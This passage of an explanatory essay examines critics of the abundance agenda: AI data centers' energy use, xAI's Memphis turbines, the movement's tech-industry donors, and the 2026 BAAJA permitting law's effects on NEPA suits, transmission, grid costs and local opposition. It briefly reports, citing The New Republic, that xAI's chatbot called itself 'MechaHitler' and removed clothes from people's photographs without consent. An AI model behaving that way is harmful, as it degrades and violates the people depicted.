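The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, calls the agenda a "very convenient tool" for justifying AI's growing use of energy. Klein and Thompson want to reduce the country's reliance on fossil fuels from 60 percent in 2022 to almost nothing, but data centers have doubled their share of national energy use since 2018, and they use renewable power that could have replaced coal and gas elsewhere. AI Now thinks this should worry the agenda's supporters, but sees them drifting toward an alliance with politicians who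 cite AI as a reason to produce more fossil fuels. It points to an April 2025 order in which Trump used data center demand to justify more coal mining.

AI Now also denies that the demand is inevitable. Companies chose to pursue ever larger models, it argues, and in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek matched leading American models with far fewer resources. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded to DeepSeek by predicting that more efficient AI would lead to much more demand. Efficiency alone may therefore not reduce electricity use. The objection still exposes a gap in the agenda, because Klein and Thompson promise more of what people need but don't say how much computing that includes.

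AI Now shows that technology companies want permits, energy and public money, but gives little evidence that they use the abundance agenda to get them. The Revolving Door Project has collected quotations that provide some. Gary Winslett, a senior adviser at Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that with plenty of clean energy "we can meet the demand from new data centers", and that the country needs abundance to get there.

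The New Republic counters Klein and Thompson's claim that America can't build by pointing to the enormous data centers that companies are putting up, often against the wishes of the people nearby. The magazine says residents fight back mainly with public hearings, air quality standards and lawsuits, the same procedures that supporters of the agenda want to weaken. By its account, communities have used such procedures to block or delay tens of billions of dollars' worth of projects.

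The data center boom is weaker evidence against the book than it appears. As The New Republic concedes, data centers, apartment buildings and power lines face different restrictions. AI companies can also pay for lawyers, private power plants and other ways to avoid delays that a builder of modest apartments can't afford. Klein and Thompson's account is consistent with a system that lets the richest builders proceed and stops the others.

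The point about residents is stronger. A state that limits lawsuits to get more apartments may also make it harder to stop a gas plant next to a school. Lawmakers could apply the limits only to housing and clean energy, but they would then have to decide which projects deserve special treatment, a choice that Teachout and Kazis say the book leaves vague. These goals can also compete directly. The New Republic cites Wall Street Journal reporting that data center developers are bidding up land prices and so constraining the housing supply.

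### xAI in Memphis

The New Republic's main example is Colossus, the data center of Musk's AI company, xAI, in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the magazine, xAI began operating it without going through the permitting process, possibly illegally, and released toxic gas over a community whose air was already badly polluted. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some City Council members knew nothing about xAI's operations. The magazine presents this as an example of what happens without the "bottlenecks" that Klein and Thompson criticize.

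The data center generated power on site with gas turbines for about a year before the Shelby County Health Department granted an air permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The legal dispute was over whether turbines that stay in one place for less than a year need such a permit.

If the rules cover temporary turbines, Memphis mainly shows a failure of enforcement, because no one made xAI obey them. The remedy would be a health department with enough inspectors and political support to shut down an important company's equipment. Klein and Thompson want that kind of state capacity too, so the case would be poor evidence against them. But if temporary turbines are exempt, the critics have a much better case. A company in a hurry would have used a gap in the rules to start polluting before anyone reviewed the effects, and any new exemption written too broadly could expose neighbors of other projects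 to the same thing.

The secrecy in Memphis counts against the agenda's supporters under either reading. Many of them would rather leave decisions to elected officials than to the people who attend hearings, but some elected officials in Memphis didn't know what was happening. The Institute for Progress's proposal for confidential reviews of classified projects could cause the same problem elsewhere.

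The New Republic also asks how the public benefited from the pollution. It lists some of the worst things xAI's chatbot has done, including calling itself "MechaHitler" and removing clothes from people's photographs without their consent. The question is reasonable, but an air permit doesn't answer it, because regulators judge the turbines' emissions and not what the computers are used for.

### Donors and sponsors

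Critics also suspect that the technology industry's money has shaped the agenda. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker launched by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, announced a $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund. The New Republic reports that half the money came from Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Another major funder, John Arnold, made his fortune in energy trading and has since joined Meta's board to advise on energy for its data centers.

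Chamber of Progress, whose funders include Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, helped sponsor the movement's 2025 conference. Speakers included Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy and Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI Action Plan. The New Republic judged from the schedule that AI received as much attention as housing.

In early 2026 Axios reported on a new group called Next American Era, which promotes similar ideas. Its leader, Cheri Bustos, is a former Democratic congresswoman who became a lobbyist after leaving Congress in 2023. Her clients included OpenAI and Oracle, which connects her closely to the industry but doesn't show who pays for the new group.

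The Nation (2025) argues that corporate interests use the agenda to redirect Democrats' anger at them toward bureaucracy and the left. It quotes Thompson as saying that the word oligarchy "does a terrible job of describing today's problems".

At the 2025 conference, Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank in the abundance movement, denied that donors had organized the movement. "Abundance is bottom-up," he said, and described how think tanks, activists, officials, philanthropists and investors had found one another. As The New Republic points out, those are mostly professionals and donors, and a grassroots movement would need a mass membership.

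Bruenig, writing for People's Policy Project, finds the strategy in the book's conclusion, which quotes the historian Gary Gerstle as saying that a new political order needs rich donors, think tanks and influence over the media. Bruenig compares the agenda to education reform, which was also popular with donors and moved 8 percent of public school students into charter schools. He says people may dislike such a strategy, but it could still work.

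Some in the movement want to keep their distance from AI. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled being asked for the movement's position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." But Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, listed AI as one of five core policy areas in a report that left out public transit.

Some evidence also counts against the idea that industry simply controls the agenda. Open Philanthropy began funding work on the book's themes in 2015, years before the data center boom. The New Republic acknowledges that *The Argument*, a magazine supported by Arnold, Collison and Open Philanthropy, has published articles critical of the AI industry. Thompson has also written about AI's downsides.

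Funding can help explain why an idea gets conferences and staff, and perhaps why AI is on the list of core areas and transit isn't. It doesn't show whether environmental reviews take too long or whether a city needs more homes. A better test of influence is what these groups do when their donors' interests conflict with the agenda's goals, such as when a company wants to build a data center on land that could hold housing, or when a permitting bill helps gas more than clean power.

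## What the 2026 permitting law and data center opposition show

President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) on December 3, 2026. It is the biggest overhaul in decades of the federal process for approving energy and infrastructure projects, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026). The law removes many of the federal obstacles that the abundance movement complains about. In response to public anger about data centers, it also makes them pay more for the electricity grid.

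### How the law passed

Two Republican senators, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee, and two Democrats, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, introduced the *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* on September 30 (U.S. Senate, 2026). The four lead their parties on the Senate's environment and energy committees. Congress had last made major changes to federal permitting in 2005. It voted down a bill by Senator Joe Manchin in 2022, and another bill in 2024 never reached the Senate floor, according to *Estimating the US Energy System Impacts of BAAJA*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (King, Bower and colleagues, 2026).

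The senators added their text to H.R. 2347, originally a House bill to exempt damages paid to victims of sexual abuse from tax, and kept the exemption. The Senate passed the combined bill 62–33 on November 19 and the House agreed 249–176 on December 1, according to LegiList's tracking page, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2025). Both margins were much narrower than those for the housing act in June.

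### Reviews, lawsuits and permits

BAAJA keeps NEPA but makes it a much weaker veto point. Opponents used to have six years to sue over an environmental review, and a judge who found a flaw could cancel the approval and freeze construction. Now they have 150 days, only those who commented on the project during the public comment period can sue, and a court that finds a flaw can only send the review back to the agency for correction. The law also requires reviews for fewer federal actions. Agencies have until June 1, 2027 to rewrite their procedures, according to Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026).

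Klein and Thompson blame fear of lawsuits for much of the length of these studies, so this change addresses their complaint directly. An agency with less fear of lawsuits can write a shorter study, but it can also write a careless one, because a mistake will no longer stop the project and the builder may have finished much of the work before the agency corrects it. Under the comment rule, residents who learn of a project late lose their chance to sue, which matters when companies and officials keep plans secret, as they did in Memphis.

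Another part of the law protects projects that already have a permit. President Biden revoked the permit for the Keystone XL oil pipeline in 2021, and in 2025 the Trump administration ordered work to stop on offshore wind farms the government had already approved. Both parties therefore had projects to protect. The Institute for Progress' *How the Permitting Deal Works* (2026) calls the problem "political abuse" and describes the remedy as limits on agencies' authority over permits, backed by strong penalties.

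Earthjustice, an environmental law group, objects that these provisions "cast permits in stone". The provisions cover projects of all kinds, not only wind farms, and stop agencies from responding to new science. Earthjustice's *Guide to the Impacts of the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026), written before the Senate vote, found only narrow exceptions, none of which covered a permit that an earlier administration had issued illegally. If the final law has the same gap, the shorter deadline for lawsuits makes it worse. After 150 days, opponents can no longer challenge the review in court, and a new administration that discovers the violation may be unable to withdraw the permit.

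The law changes much more than NEPA. Nationwide permits under the Clean Water Act, which cover common types of construction, will last ten years instead of five. Consultations on endangered species get shorter deadlines, and fewer projects need a historic preservation review. Oil and gas companies no longer need federal permits to drill on land the federal government doesn't own, and geothermal, nuclear, hydropower and renewable projects get faster approvals.

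### Power lines

The law's transmission provisions have the widest support. An interstate gas pipeline needs approval from one main regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), whereas a power line has needed approval from every state it crosses. Federal reviews have also been slower for power lines. King and colleagues report that the median full environmental impact statement took 34 months for a transmission project and 15 for a pipeline, based on 53 transmission and 35 pipeline reviews since 2010.

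BAAJA gives FERC more power to permit certain interstate lines, so one state's refusal will matter less. It also changes who pays for them. A line from a windy region to a distant city may cross states whose residents gain little from it, and each region would like the others to pay. Representative Josh Harder, a California Democrat, called the cost-sharing rules "by far probably the most important part of this bill" in an interview for DiGangi's *BAAJA gives federal regulators 'bigger hammer' to break transmission blocks* (2026).

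The Rhodium Group study modeled the bill as the senators introduced it. Developers would build transmission lines between regions at nearly three times the average rate of the past decade or more, and would add 17 to 249 gigawatts of clean power through 2040 that they wouldn't otherwise build. Exports of liquefied natural gas would also rise by 8 to 15 percent. US greenhouse gas emissions in 2040 would be 5 to 148 million metric tons lower than without the bill. The low end of that range is close to nothing for a country that emits several billion tons a year. The estimate also excludes emissions from burning the additional gas abroad.

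These results give some support to Thompson's hope that AI's demand for power would lead to permitting reform that also helps clean energy. St. John (2026) reports in *Transmission lines are the big winner of new permitting reform bill* that even environmental groups that fought the bill called its transmission reforms vital to climate goals. But those reforms came in the same bill as provisions the groups opposed.

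The law may also address one complaint from the antimonopoly critics, who argued that established utilities would block competitors even if Congress fixed permitting. The four sponsors' substitute text, the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2026), has a section prohibiting rights of first refusal, which let an established utility claim a new transmission line in its territory before rivals can bid. Another section covers the governance of the regional organizations that run the grid.

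Much now depends on FERC, which has to issue permits for lines, oversee planning and cost sharing, speed up grid connections and write rules for data centers. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, says the main question is how the commission will prioritize this work. A law meant to remove delays could create new ones if FERC can't hire quickly enough, which is the kind of state capacity failure Klein and Thompson describe. The substitute text has sections on FERC's staffing and fees, so the sponsors saw this problem.

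### What delays data centers

Because many data centers on private land need no federal review, BAAJA will affect them mostly through their power supply. Developers have proposed about 90 gigawatts of on-site power plants, according to Evergreen Action's *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026). This is good evidence that grid connection is a serious obstacle, since few companies would run their own power plants if they could soon connect to the grid. Earthjustice found that 80 percent of the data centers being developed with their own power will rely on gas, as reported in Heatmap's *The Data Center Backlash Is Coming for Permitting Reform* (2026).

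Evergreen Action, a climate group that supported the bill, argues that building transmission lines faster will bring clean power to the grid and reduce the rush to on-site gas. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 gigawatts of power plants and storage were waiting to connect. Renewable energy and storage made up 85 percent of that, although some of the projects are speculative. But a company that needs power in 2027 can't wait for a line that nobody has begun to build, and the law may help it get a gas pipeline in the meantime.

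Project Jupiter, a huge data center that Oracle and OpenAI are developing in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how several kinds of delay can affect one site. Heatmap's *A Giant Data Center Offers a Permitting Reform Test Case* (2026) describes the project's difficulties as of October 2026. The developers plan to generate power on site with gas fuel cells, which they say will be much cleaner than turbines. They need a state air permit and a gas pipeline that requires federal approval.

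The air permit has been the larger problem. The developers asked for permission to emit more carbon dioxide than the state's three largest cities combined. New Mexico's Supreme Court paused the application, then lifted the pause in mid-September. In October the Santa Fe New Mexican published emails in which state officials and project staff discussed independent modeling that predicted more pollution than the developers had predicted. Oracle then announced it would try to cut the site's emissions by more than 30 percent.

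BAAJA would have changed little of this. NEPA governs federal agencies, so the new limits on NEPA lawsuits don't apply to a state air permit or a case about it in state court. The episode also supports the critics' view of permitting, because scrutiny of the application seems to have led to a cleaner plan. A supporter could reply that the state should have had reliable modeling from the start and might then have secured the same improvement sooner.

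The law matters more for the pipeline. New Mexico's Justice Department argues that FERC's environmental assessment was inadequate because it didn't properly consider the data center that the pipeline would serve. That argument was already difficult because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2025, in a case about a Utah railway, that an agency reviewing one project under NEPA need not study the effects of separate projects that the first one makes possible. Under BAAJA, even if the state won, the pipeline would probably keep its approval while FERC corrected its assessment. But if Jupiter's developers get the pipeline without the air permit, the faster federal process won't help them generate power.

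### Who pays for the grid

A new data center can raise or lower other customers' bills. Suppose a utility spends $1 billion a year on its grid and sells 10 million megawatt-hours of electricity, so grid costs are $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then raises sales to 12.5 million megawatt-hours. If serving it adds only $100 million a year in costs, everyone's charge falls to $88 because the cost of the existing grid is spread over more electricity. If serving it adds $500 million, the charge rises to $120 because households help pay for lines they didn't need.

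BAAJA is meant to prevent the second outcome. It requires utilities to charge data centers more for transmission and use the extra money to lower other customers' charges. *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* (Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that utilities could collect $55 billion in transmission costs from data centers this way, $35 billion more than data centers might pay under current policy. Arnold Ventures, John Arnold's philanthropy, supported the study. Arnold is an abundance funder and sits on Meta's board, so in this case a donor's money went to research on a policy that would raise Meta's costs.

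King and colleagues project that the bill would lower the average household's electricity bill by $50 to $78 in 2040, or about $4 to $6.50 a month. Part of the saving would come from the rule on data center costs, and part from cheaper power plants that new lines would connect. The benefit is modest and a long way off, and the projection is little guide to what families will pay while companies are building the data centers.

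More states were already adopting large-load tariffs, which set special rates and conditions for very large customers, when the House passed a separate bill to protect ratepayers in September 2026. *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026) reports that the research firm ClearView Energy Partners said the bill would "largely reinforce" this shift. BAAJA sets out further protections that states can adopt. Evergreen Action says these minimum safeguards go beyond what many states do now and would keep families from paying for equipment if a data center closes or never opens. Because states regulate retail rates, households' protection will still depend partly on where they live.

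Higher transmission charges probably won't encourage much more on-site gas generation, because AI companies care more about when they can connect to the grid than what they pay. In theory, the charges could encourage some, because a data center that never connects, such as the one Project Jupiter's developers intend to build, would avoid them.

The protections may already be under threat. An unsigned draft letter to House leaders, *House Oppose Exemptions to Data Center Ratepayer Protections* (2026), says the Senate passed S. 5854 without debate or a vote, and that it would exempt data centers from some of the protections. An unsigned draft is weak evidence, and the House would still have to agree. But broad exemptions would undercut the main argument that BAAJA's supporters made to people worried about their utility bills.

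### Whether a community may refuse

Seventy-one percent of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home, up from 42 percent a year earlier, according to polling reported in Heatmap's *What the Permitting Bill Says About Data Centers* (2026). Heatmap counted fights over data centers in hundreds of towns and says the issue dominated the 2026 midterm elections.

Opponents of BAAJA made use of this. Within hours of the bill's release, environmental groups planned to link it to data centers, according to a leaked call transcript. Heatmap reports that Earthjustice warned the bill would "fast-track the dirty data center buildout", and that a powerful House Democrat said it was really about data centers and the energy they need. Some supporters claimed that it wouldn't help data centers at all. Heatmap rejected both accounts. The opponents' message was plainly tactical but partly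 true, since any data center that needs a federal permit or a new pipeline stands to benefit.

In polling, seven in ten people say they would oppose a data center nearby, so neighbors who object at hearings are probably expressing a common view. This weakens the abundance movement's argument that the people who attend hearings don't represent everyone else.

The poll still doesn't show that most Americans want fewer data centers. People may use AI every day and want the computers somewhere else, just as they may want reliable electricity without a power line behind their house. If every town refuses, nobody gets the service, but one town's refusal usually does less damage than it would in housing. A nurse who works in San Francisco needs a home nearby, while a data center can serve her from another state. A company turned away by one county can look for another that wants the tax revenue,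 until refusals become so common that few good sites remain.

The Institute for Progress proposed building on federal land partly because doing so can avoid local refusals. The Wilderness Society, a conservation group, now wants a temporary ban on data centers on public lands, chiefly the roughly half a billion acres the Interior Department manages. Sara Chieffo of the League of Conservation Voters told Heatmap that communities across the political spectrum want enforceable safeguards for their budgets, air and water, and "a say in what their actual communities look like." BAAJA deals mainly with the first of these.

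None of the main provisions in LegiList's summary takes zoning authority away from local governments, so a town that could reject a data center before December 3 can generally still do so. The sponsors' text also includes a Data Center Community Assistance Program, which Evergreen Action says will give local governments technical help to evaluate proposals before they agree to them. The program gives towns no new power to refuse, but it could help a small county negotiate with one of the world's richest companies over noise, water and taxes. It would help most where officials share what they learn with residents before the vote.
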